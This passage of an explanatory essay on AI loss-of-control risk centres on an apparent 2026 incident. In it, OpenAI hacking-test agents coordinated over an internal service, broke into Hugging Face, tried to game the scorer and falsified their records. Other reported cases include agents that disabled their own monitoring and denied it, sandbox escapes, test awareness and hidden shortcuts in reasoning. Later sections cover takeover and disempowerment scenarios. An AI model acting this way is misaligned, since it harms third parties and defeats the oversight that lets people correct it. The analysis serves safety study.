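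Another problem is that customers want AI that does work for them, so companies are building agents, while a predictor only answers questions. Bengio told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in April 2026 that he could turn the predictor into an agent by asking it how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal safely, and then choosing the best one. He believes the same kind of mathematics can make this agent safe. But the 2026 paper does not cover such agents, and choosing the action the predictor rates highest is again subject to Goodhart's law. A program that searches through thousands of plans will tend to find the ones whose harm the predictor underestimates.

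*AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) quotes LeCun as recommending "the exact opposite" of Bengio's approach. He thinks AI systems should have goals, and that engineers should build them so that they can only pursue the goals people give them, within safety limits. *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024) presents this as a way to make AI steerable as well as capable. According to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he compares the task to making aeroplanes safe and considers major harm extremely unlikely if engineers do it properly.

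A system that couldn't break its limits would be much better than one that has only learned to respect them. But somebody would still have to write the goals and limits without leaving loopholes, which was the first problem in the argument. LeCun's comparison with aeroplanes is also less comforting than he intends. Aviation became safe partly because investigators studied each crash and engineers corrected the cause, a method that fails if the first serious accident is irreversible.

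Bengio's plan may come too late. LawZero, the non-profit he founded to develop Scientist AI, had raised about $35 million by April, but training a model to compete with the leading ones would cost billions. He says the method could reuse most of the existing techniques and data, and might produce more capable systems. Wiblin was sceptical, since companies would presumably be investing in it if that were true. Bengio replied that he had not yet published the mathematics, and that companies under fierce competition concentrate on small improvements to what they already have. He published the paper in July. The most realistic near-term use of Scientist AI is as a guardrail for existing agents, because that doesn't require anyone to stop building agents.

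Even if researchers completely solved the technical problem, people could still misuse AI. Someone who wanted AI to replace humanity could remove the guardrail or tell a system to look after itself. Bengio is now optimistic enough about his design to think that a small group using AI to seize power is probably a more likely catastrophe than AI escaping control by accident.

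## What incidents and tests show about loss of control

Until 2026, most of the evidence for the argument about loss of control came from theory and from simple agents that did harmless things in simulations. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into another company's systems, and more cases followed. In the best-documented one, agents wrote in their reasoning that they were out of bounds but kept going, and their developer took days to notice. People did stop the agents once they noticed. The newest models do much better in controlled tests, but there are reasons to doubt those results.

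### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI used a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. In each of the test's 898 tasks, an agent must use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a *flag*. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone and without internet access. It switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking to see the full extent of the models' abilities.

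Many of the tasks were probably impossible. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be broken in the intended way, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks. Agents that got stuck looked for other ways to pass. On 8 July, one found that it could leave messages for the others in an internal service that supplied them all with software.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that had used this message board by 13 July. The agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI gave them access to its records but did not pay them.

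The agents also reached the internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws. On 10 July, one of them found login details that users of the model-sharing site Hugging Face had accidentally made public. By the next day, agents were running their own code on Hugging Face's servers, and about 700 eventually took part. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that they ran code on 41 servers, obtained passwords and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

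Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an attack that AI agents carried out from start to finish. By then the company had locked the agents out, reported the break-in to law enforcement and found no sign of tampering with the models its users share, but it did not yet know whose agents they were. Its investigators first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the safeguards on those models could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests, so the investigators used a downloadable Chinese model instead.

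OpenAI had several chances to discover the problem earlier. The dates in the table come from OpenAI's reports and Forlini (2026), *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

| Date in 2026 | Warning sign | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant this was |
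| 27 June | A security alert led staff to agents that were using an internal service to exchange messages | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashed the service | OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
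| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI began stopping the tests and traced the break-in to its own agents the next day |

OpenAI (2026) publicly took responsibility on 21 July, calling the breach "an unprecedented cyber incident" and saying that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That was accurate but flattering, since the team made the discovery three days after Hugging Face's announcement and six days after it had locked the agents out. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, thanked OpenAI for its cooperation and added that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret". By late August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) was calling the breach a "warning shot" that should never have happened.

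### What the agents were trying to do

Wijk and colleagues found that most of the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's first statement had said that the agents broke in to steal the test answers. Within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring program would also check how they got the flag. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check, so the agents could have submitted their flags on the first day and received full marks.

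The agents understood their instructions, which said they had to use the intended flaw. In their written reasoning, they often acknowledged that Hugging Face was off limits. One noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then continued: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack joined in. A few refused. Another agent vetoed a plan to email a real researcher and ask for access to data, because it would be manipulation. Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that actually alerted one.

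Some of this looks like instrumental convergence, the theory of which predicts that agents will pursue resources. An AI-assisted analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour found that 66 were interested in gaining passwords or access that might be useful more generally, though Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these classifications closely. The agents showed much less sign of self-preservation. Several agreed to experiments that they expected to ruin or end their own runs, because the results would help the others. One concluded that its chances of success were already close to zero and called the sacrifice "rational". A group whose members will sacrifice themselves for a shared goal could be harder to stop than one agent that protects itself.

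The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained false entries, all of them small and obvious tests. The agents were trying to deceive the automatic scorer, and there were only rare and weak signs that they were trying to deceive people. This is only partly reassuring, because human investigators rely on the same records.

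The three investigators had only six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they could study and could remove confidential information from their report. They had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They caught it making errors and say they cannot rule out that it misled them. The main findings are probably sound, because they match OpenAI's account and the investigators checked samples by hand. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people is less certain, because it depends on a search that could have missed the best-hidden cases.

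### Other cases

Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models hacked outside companies during tests. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Anthropic traced all three to the same mistake by Irregular, the contractor running the tests, which had left the models connected to the internet.

OpenAI then began to publish incidents regularly. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes the first batch under OpenAI's new reporting scheme, including one in which an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient". *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* (Kanchwala) reports that models in this batch hid errors, misused login details and moved files online. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) covers a further batch on 16 October, involving financial,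 medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of these incidents "critical", but discovered and disclosed them only months after they happened. By then the total was 19 incidents, most of them from May or June.

In June, one agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government did not hear about the breach until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

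On 20 October, OpenAI described two recent cases that did less visible damage but may matter more for loss of control. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of them then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested this could be "benign" over-persistence but admitted it had no satisfying explanation. Whatever the cause, weakened monitoring makes an agent's next mistake harder to catch.

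These cases do not show how often agents misbehave, because OpenAI has not published the number of times its agents worked as intended, which must be vastly larger. A company that looks harder will also find more incidents, so OpenAI's long list does not mean its models are worse than its competitors'. Disclosure is mostly voluntary. Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not cover these events.

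### A preview, or a failure of security

In the TIME article *AI Is at a Turning Point*, Bengio (2026) calls the recent incidents "a real-world preview of what it looks like to lose control of AI". He has long argued that training systems to maximise a reward tends to produce such behaviour, and OpenAI's findings give his argument some support. During a training run that helped produce the research model, agents searched increasingly often for hidden files and for the code that graded them, and training then reinforced this behaviour. Unauthorised messages between agents also became more common as training went on. OpenAI says only that the reinforced cheating "may have contributed" to what happened in July.

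The other reading is that the agents were too persistent at a narrow task and that people had failed to secure the test. In its first statement, OpenAI described the models as "hyperfocused" on "a rather narrow testing goal". ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* notes that both companies' reports put much of the blame on minor operational mistakes and tasks that were too difficult or impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of ExploitGym but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board.

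There is good evidence that human decisions made the breach possible. OpenAI found that using the public ChatGPT's instructions and set-up could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. It also had software that checks models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of this software would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because the company made it after studying the breach.

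Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, reports that critics had already accused OpenAI in February of skipping safeguards that its own policy required against misaligned behaviour. OpenAI replied that the model in question could not work by itself for long periods, but the agents in July worked for days. Xbow, a company whose AI agents probe clients' systems with permission, made a similar mistake when it forgot to switch on its guardrails in a laboratory test. Its agent broke into a system, stole login details and used them to explore the target's workplace chat.

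Poor security let the agents get out of the test, but it doesn't explain why hundreds of them continued after acknowledging that they were out of bounds. Their goal was narrow, but that isn't very comforting, because the coffee argument applies to narrow goals too.

"Preview" is a better description than "loss of control" as Bengio and colleagues define it, because people could still stop the agents. Hugging Face expelled the agents by itself, and OpenAI began stopping its tests on the day of the alert that exposed them. The agents also interfered with each other and made plans based on a false belief about the scorer. Future agents may be better organised and might target the people watching them instead of a scoring program.

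#### What would separate the two readings

Several experiments could help decide between these readings. *Concrete Evaluations to Investigate the OpenAI Model That Hacked Hugging Face* proposes telling the model that OpenAI's researchers will watch its progress closely. If it then attacks much less often, it probably knew they would object and went ahead because it did not expect them to notice or intervene. If the warning makes no difference, the model may not understand what they want, or may understand and not care. Researchers would then need to forbid the attack explicitly to find out which.

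Another experiment would give the same model tasks it can solve, or a way to report that a task is impossible. If the misbehaviour almost disappears, over-persistence is a good explanation. If agents still gather passwords and weaken monitoring during ordinary work, the problem is broader. The October cases began with routine instructions, which suggests the broader problem, but two unexplained cases are too few to confirm it.

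In May and June, the research model's training environment let agents message each other and reach the internet, which OpenAI had not intended. The most informative experiment would be to repeat the training with those openings closed. If the model still learned to look for them, that would support Bengio's view. If it did not, better security during training might prevent much of the problem.

Outsiders cannot run these experiments. OpenAI sensibly deactivated and encrypted the research model after the breach, so Wijk and colleagues could not query it. They also had no mandate to examine how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR wants independent investigations of such root causes, according to The Decoder.

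### Controlled tests

Tests can show how often models misbehave, which a list of incidents cannot. In its hacking tests, AISI looked for cheating, meaning any action that was prohibited or outside the scope of the task. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* reports that every model tried to cheat at least some of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. When AISI questioned the models afterwards, they often did not admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time.

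Anthropic's results for its newest models are much better. It tests them in a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, an isolated computer environment that an agent is supposed to stay inside. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the share of scenarios in which each model used login details or files from outside:

| Model | Share of scenarios |
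|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

A fall of more than 90% within months suggests that developers can reduce this kind of misbehaviour quickly once they measure it. Anthropic rates the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low, but a rate of 3.1% could matter to a company that runs thousands of agents. If that rate applied to the 1,200 agents on OpenAI's message board, about 37 would have broken the rules. In July, one agent was enough to find the Hugging Face logins and share them with the rest.

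The larger doubt is whether the models behave the same way outside a test. Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being in a test more often than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

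An extreme example shows why this weakens a good result. Suppose a model suspects a test in 960 of 1,000 runs and behaves perfectly in all of them. In the other 40 runs it suspects nothing, and it misbehaves in 30 of them. Its overall rate of misbehaviour would be 3%, which looks excellent, but its rate in the runs where it didn't suspect a test would be 75%.

Nobody has shown that Mythos 5.2 is like this. The 96% and the 3.1% come from different tests, and a model can consider that it might be in a test without changing what it does. A model that suspects a test may also still behave badly. The agents at OpenAI knew they were in a test, and their interest in how it worked led them to attack a real company. The result from Anthropic's sandbox is therefore encouraging evidence about how the model behaves in tests, but weaker evidence about how it behaves in real use.

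### Whether written reasoning stays honest

Much of what investigators know about the July breach comes from the agents' chains of thought. The agents wrote openly about cheating and did little to disguise their reasoning, even while they falsified the records of their actions. OpenAI now monitors the reasoning of its most capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. When an alert is in the most severe category, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

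This safeguard works only while the reasoning reveals what the model is doing, and developers can damage it by accident. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that training was going well.

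Admitting to a shortcut lowered the model's score, so training favoured leaving the admission out, even if the model had no plan to deceive anyone. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in separate tests designed to tempt it to, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

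A model's reasoning may also become less informative without such a mistake. Fortune reports that OpenAI found a substantial decline in how much its Astra model's reasoning could reveal about possible misbehaviour. If the decline continues, the monitoring that OpenAI says would have caught the July agents may not catch later ones.

### Teaching models to behave

The most encouraging experiments suggest that good behaviour can carry over to situations a model has not met in training. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour then fell to about zero on a test that put them in fictional dilemmas, even though giving advice is quite different from resisting temptation. Training on stories about AI systems that behave well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution,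 Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

Kutasov and colleagues also tried training a model directly on cases like those in the test. Its test score improved, but it did no better in separate audits. The model had apparently learned to handle that kind of case without becoming more trustworthy in general.

Training that companies develop in response to incidents could have the same weakness as training on cases that resemble a test. Since July, OpenAI has been building exercises that teach agents to stop when a task is impossible, to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents and to stay within their permissions. These exercises address what went wrong at Hugging Face, but OpenAI acknowledges that future incidents may look different. It says its priority is to find methods that work against unfamiliar kinds of misalignment.

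Researchers do not yet have a reliable method of that kind. Jack Lindsey, writing for the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, said in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some kinds of training carry over better than others. But their clearest success was on one test of fictional dilemmas with older models, while the agents that broke into Hugging Face had real tools, days to work and hundreds of other agents urging them on.

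## How loss of control could lead to human extinction

The agents that broke into Hugging Face went beyond their limits, but people switched them off and nobody died. To kill or permanently overpower humanity, AI systems would have to keep running after people tried to stop them and gain lasting power in the physical world. Scientists who fear this describe two main ways it could happen. In a sudden takeover, AI systems gather resources and then remove anyone who could oppose them. In *gradual disempowerment*, people hand over so much work and judgement to AI that they can no longer influence their own institutions, even if no system ever disobeys them.

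Either route could end in extinction, but permanently disempowering humanity looks much easier than killing every human. Many of the reasons to doubt extinction do not apply to disempowerment.

### A sudden takeover

The best-known version of the takeover argument is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit. They argue that training gives a system goals its developers did not choose, and that a superintelligence with such goals would have little use for people and some reason to kill them, since they might switch it off or build a rival. It might also kill them as a side effect of using the land and energy they need to live, much as builders destroy an anthill without disliking ants.

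Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) describes in general terms how a system might gain power. It could earn or steal money, use it to run more copies of itself, and get people to help by paying or deceiving them. It might do much of this peacefully, by selling useful goods and services. It would also have a reason to behave well for a long time, because an early rebellion would give people a chance to correct it. Threats of retaliation might not deter it, since a system with copies on many computers has no obvious target.

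Some of the early steps no longer seem far-fetched. Claims Journal's *AI Doomsday Scenarios Researchers Say Could Put Humanity at Risk* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports a September warning from Anthropic's Dario Amodei that a swarm of AI agents could be capable of "taking over" the internet within months. He thought this could cause billions of dollars in damage. That would be serious crime, but far less than defeating the world's governments.

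The later steps are much vaguer. Coxon, whose resignation set off the public debate, admitted that "it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios". Yudkowsky and Soares think this matters less than it seems, because someone who plays chess against the best computer program can be sure of losing without being able to predict its moves.

The comparison is fair up to a point, but chess players start with equal forces. A strong player who starts with only a few pieces can lose to a much weaker opponent. An AI system would start with no territory or army, and would run on computers that people own and can unplug. Much of the disagreement about takeover is therefore about how far intelligence can make up for a lack of physical power, which chess games can't show.

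### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could lose its power without any AI system plotting to take it. People influence institutions deliberately when they vote or choose what to buy. Institutions also serve people because they need people's help to function, and Kulveit and colleagues think this second influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen it disappear.

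Kulveit and colleagues give the example of a cup of coffee. Someone in a rich country can buy one because farmers, drivers and baristas do work that others will pay for, and because the buyer earned money in the same way. At the time of their paper, consumer spending made up about 70% of the US economy, and about 60% of output went to pay for labour. If AI did nearly all the work more cheaply, most people would lose their main source of income, and businesses would have less reason to make what those people want.

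Governments need people too, as taxpayers, officials and soldiers who can refuse to cooperate. Governments that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and can more easily ignore them. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies and used machines as police would need its citizens even less.

Culture has had a similar limit, because ideologies that destroyed their followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems could keep spreading such ideologies regardless of the effect on people.

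People would presumably notice some of this and try to stop it, but Kulveit and colleagues think competition would make that hard. A company that waits for human managers to approve every decision may lose business to one that doesn't, and governments worry that their armies could fall behind in the same way. A remedy in one area can also weaken people's position in another. If a government taxed AI companies and gave everyone an income, people could still buy things, but they would rely on a government that no longer needed them.

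The change might feel like progress at first. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and people control all of them. AI then raises production to 1,000 units while people's share falls to 20%. People now have 200 units, so they are twice as rich, but they don't control the other 800. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative disempowerment*. If AI systems also compete for land and energy and this makes necessities five times as expensive, people's 200 units buy only as many necessities as 40 did before. When people struggle to meet even basic needs, Kulveit and colleagues call it *absolute disempowerment*.

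Extinction would come at the end of that second stage, if people could no longer obtain food or a place to live. This is the weakest part of the argument, because a very rich economy could feed everyone cheaply. People would starve only if nobody with power, human or machine, cared enough to prevent it. The earlier stages could happen without such indifference, even if developers solved alignment, because each system could do exactly what its user asked while people as a whole lost influence.

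Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in scenarios like this one, every loss of influence leads to another and nothing counteracts it. Real societies organise and fight over new technology. They also react to what they expect, as when customers who expect a bank to fail cause the failure by withdrawing their money. People who expected AI to take their power might act well before it could.

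This is a good objection to the idea of a smooth, unopposed decline, but resistance works best while institutions still need people. A dockers' strike closes a port only if dockers load the ships. If people resist after machines have replaced them, they may have little to bargain with, so timing could matter more than whether they object. Resistance could also be dangerous. Jedlička thinks some of the worst disruption may come from conflict over AI that people expect but nobody has yet built.

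### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated the probability that power-seeking AI systems would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He split the argument into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Developers can affordably build highly capable AI that makes plans and understands how power works | 65% | 65% |
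| 2. They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Building systems that don't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and cause more than $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

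The result is about 5%, but it moves a lot when only two premises change:

| Change to the premises | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 5.1% |
| 1 and 2 rise to 100% | 9.9% |
| 3 and 5 rise from 40% to 70% | 15.7% |
| 3 and 5 fall from 40% to 20% | 1.3% |

The second row roughly reflects present-day evidence. AI agents are now more persuasive than champion debaters and can break into test networks without human help, and companies are competing to build better ones. The first two premises therefore look nearly settled, and most of the remaining disagreement is about the third, fourth and fifth.

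Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10% in May 2022, without giving new figures for each premise. He had never trusted the exact number much. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. The calculation is more useful for finding where two people disagree than for measuring the risk.

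#### Why a chain might understate the risk

Carlsmith's chain of premises covers only one route to catastrophe. It leaves out gradual disempowerment without power-seeking systems, and people who use AI to seize power. If an unrelated route also had a 5% chance of ending in catastrophe, the total would be nearly 10%. Carlsmith accepts that his figure is a lower bound even for AI systems that seek power, because some could cause a catastrophe without all his premises being true.

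Long chains of premises also tend to produce low probabilities. People are reluctant to call anything 99% certain, so each extra premise lowers the estimate. Six premises at 90% each give 53%, and twelve give 28%. Yudkowsky calls this kind of mistake the "multiple stage fallacy".

Another problem is that the premises are linked. Suppose there is a 50% chance that alignment is hard, and that premises 3 and 5 are each 70% likely if it is hard and 10% likely if it is easy. Each is then 40% likely overall, and multiplying the two gives 16%. But they tend to be true together, so the correct probability is 25%. Carlsmith avoids this mistake in principle, because he estimates each premise as if the earlier ones had come true. In practice, it is hard to imagine a world where AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage and to judge the next step from there.

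#### Why it might overstate the risk

An argument with few premises can leave out steps that might fail. A trillion dollars in damage, roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, is far from the permanent defeat of humanity. To get from premise 4 to premise 5, AI systems might have to gain control of physical resources, survive the human response and learn to manage without human workers. If each step has a 75% chance, the chance of all three is 42%, close to Carlsmith's 40%. If each has a 50% chance, the chance of all three is only 12.5%, and his final estimate falls from 5.1% to 1.6%.

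Carlsmith also tried a version with only three premises and again got about 5%. This is a weak check because he deliberately kept his numbers consistent. He has broader doubts because detailed visions of the future are usually wrong, and most of the people he discusses this one with already worry about it.

The worry about hidden steps is more serious for extinction than for disempowerment, because killing everyone takes more steps than gaining control. The point about other routes applies mostly to disempowerment, which can happen without a takeover.

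### How hard it would be to kill everyone

In 2025 a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, studied whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, the scientist, explains their method in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* They hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. They considered only whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to.

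They concluded that nuclear war would probably leave survivors, even if AI somehow launched all 12,000-plus warheads in the world. Ordinary climate change would not cause extinction either, since people could move towards the poles. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population.

But the team could not rule out extinction. It judged a deliberately designed pandemic a plausible threat, though an AI would also have to reach communities that isolated themselves. Greenhouse gases much more potent than carbon dioxide could in principle make the planet uninhabitable if someone produced enough of them undetected.

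Vermeer's team thought an AI would need four things to succeed:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough
- the ability to keep going without people, because it would have to pursue the survivors after society collapsed

An AI would need all four to cause human extinction, so it could not do so by accident. The study concluded that causing extinction would be very hard but not impossible, which is a weaker claim than its original hypothesis. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. The study's finding about nuclear weapons depends partly on present safeguards. Claims Journal reports that RAND saw no way for AI to cause nuclear weapons to be used "at present", but thought this could change if governments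 involve AI in launch decisions.

The Associated Press also quoted Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council. He called the extinction arguments "sci-fi" and said AI companies find them tempting because they help with recruitment. Ball's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* similarly calls extinction a story the AI industry has imposed on everyone else. Companies may well benefit from sounding important, but the story could still be true. The RAND study is a better reason for doubt because it examines the physical steps to extinction.

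#### Control without killing everyone

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on these dangers, thinks RAND studied the wrong question. Its reply, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, points out that conquerors rarely kill everyone. In 1940 the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, and the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. At the same ratio, about a million deaths would make the world's eight billion people surrender. An AI in control could then take as long as it liked to cause extinction, if it wanted to.

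This is a strong reply to anyone who takes the RAND study as evidence that people would stay in charge, but the analogy leaves out a lot. The Dutch surrendered to an army that was already in their country and could clearly bomb more cities. An AI would need a comparable threat, such as control of weapons or of systems people need to survive. Governments with nuclear weapons and time to react might also be less willing to surrender.

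The Observatory also objects that a superintelligence might use methods other than the three RAND examined. That could be true, but nobody can test the claim because nobody can describe those methods. The objection is a reason not to be certain that humanity would survive, but it isn't evidence that humanity would go extinct.

#### Reactions to early disasters

People would probably respond to smaller disasters before they faced one that was fatal to humanity. Carlsmith expects failures of growing severity to lead to recalls, new laws and perhaps international bans. Countries have held back other technologies. Accidents led the United States and others to build less nuclear power, and governments have largely kept scientists from cloning humans.

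He also describes how this could fail. AI might improve too quickly for people to learn from each failure. Safer systems might cost more or work less well, so cautious companies would fall behind careless ones. Or misaligned systems might behave well until they were strong enough to win, leaving people no early disaster to learn from.

The Hugging Face breach partly supports both sides. OpenAI tightened its safeguards afterwards, but its staff had let the tests continue despite several warning signs. People seem likely to respond to a visible disaster, but they may explain away a more ambiguous warning.

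#### Dependence on human industry

AI runs on chips, electricity and machinery that people make and repair. A modern chip factory costs billions of dollars and depends on suppliers around the world. An AI that killed everyone today would soon stop working, so RAND lists the ability to keep running without people as one of its four requirements for AI to cause human extinction.

This makes extinction within a few years look very unlikely. Coxon told the television presenter Anderson Cooper that the human species might not exist in five years. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, dismisses that prospect, although he accepts that AI poses many real risks and that some of what Coxon says is true. For extinction to happen by about 2031, AI systems would need to replace miners, electricians and builders as well as office workers, or find a way to do without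 them, and progress in software alone would not be enough for that.

AI's dependence on people protects them less over a longer period. A system that could wait would have a reason to keep people alive until machines could do their work, and companies are already trying to build such machines for ordinary commercial reasons. The two routes could combine, because gradual automation would give AI the factories and robots it now lacks and make a later takeover much easier.

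### Why permanent disempowerment counts with extinction

Researchers group disempowerment with extinction because humanity could not recover from either. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, contrast both with disasters that affect about a tenth of the world's population but allow eventual recovery. People can learn from such a disaster and prevent the next one, which they could not do after extinction or permanent disempowerment.

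Some people would not regard every loss of power as a catastrophe. An AI that took over might treat people kindly, and they might be healthier and richer than they are now. This is one reason Carlsmith gave his sixth premise, that permanent disempowerment would be a catastrophe, a probability of 95% rather than 100%. He thinks it might eventually be right to share power with AI, but that people should choose this deliberately rather than have it forced on them. Someone who put the sixth premise at only 20% would get a total of 1.1% from his premises instead of 5.1%.

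Extinction is also the only outcome that is certainly irreversible, whereas disempowerment might not be permanent. People have overthrown governments that seemed secure, often because soldiers or police stopped obeying orders. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would lose this last resort if machines did those jobs. They may be right, but no government has yet replaced its soldiers and police with machines.

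Counting extinction and permanent disempowerment together also makes the debate confusing. As Axios notes, some people who give a p(doom) mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. Suppose a scientist thinks there is a 10% chance of permanent disempowerment, including a 1% chance that everyone dies. The scientist can honestly report a p(doom) of 10%, and many listeners will hear a 10% chance that AI kills them and their families. A critic who shows that killing everyone is nearly impossible has addressed only one of those ten percentage points. People who warn about AI can confuse the two outcomes as well. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is a reason to worry about who will hold power in an automated economy, but it gives little support to Hubinger's statement that AI could kill all humans.

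## Why the pace of progress alarms some scientists

People usually make dangerous technologies safer by learning from accidents, which takes time. Some scientists fear that *automated AI research*, in which AI systems do the research and engineering that produce better AI systems, will leave little time for this. If each generation of AI helps to build the next one sooner, a system that nobody can stop may come soon after a warning like the Hugging Face breach.

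Warnings about speed often treat three claims as one: that AI is progressing fast, that its progress is speeding up, and that safety work cannot keep pace. Each needs its own evidence, because a technology can improve quickly at a steady rate, and faster progress isn't necessarily more dangerous if safety work speeds up too. There is very good evidence that progress is fast, and decent though incomplete evidence that it is speeding up. The claim about safety work depends more on judgement.

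### Christiano's argument

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who once worked at OpenAI, explained the fear in September 2026 when he joined the board of the non-profit that oversees the company. His argument starts with AI systems that can do all AI research without people. OpenAI had predicted that it might have such systems within 18 months. Christiano thinks it could take several months to several years.

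Once AI does all of a company's AI research, any improvement in how the company trains AI also improves the systems doing the research. The company can also run more of them on the same chips, so they find the next improvement sooner. But new ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out, and testing ideas takes computing power. Christiano thinks this feedback loop might be strong enough to overcome both obstacles, though he calls the evidence very uncertain.

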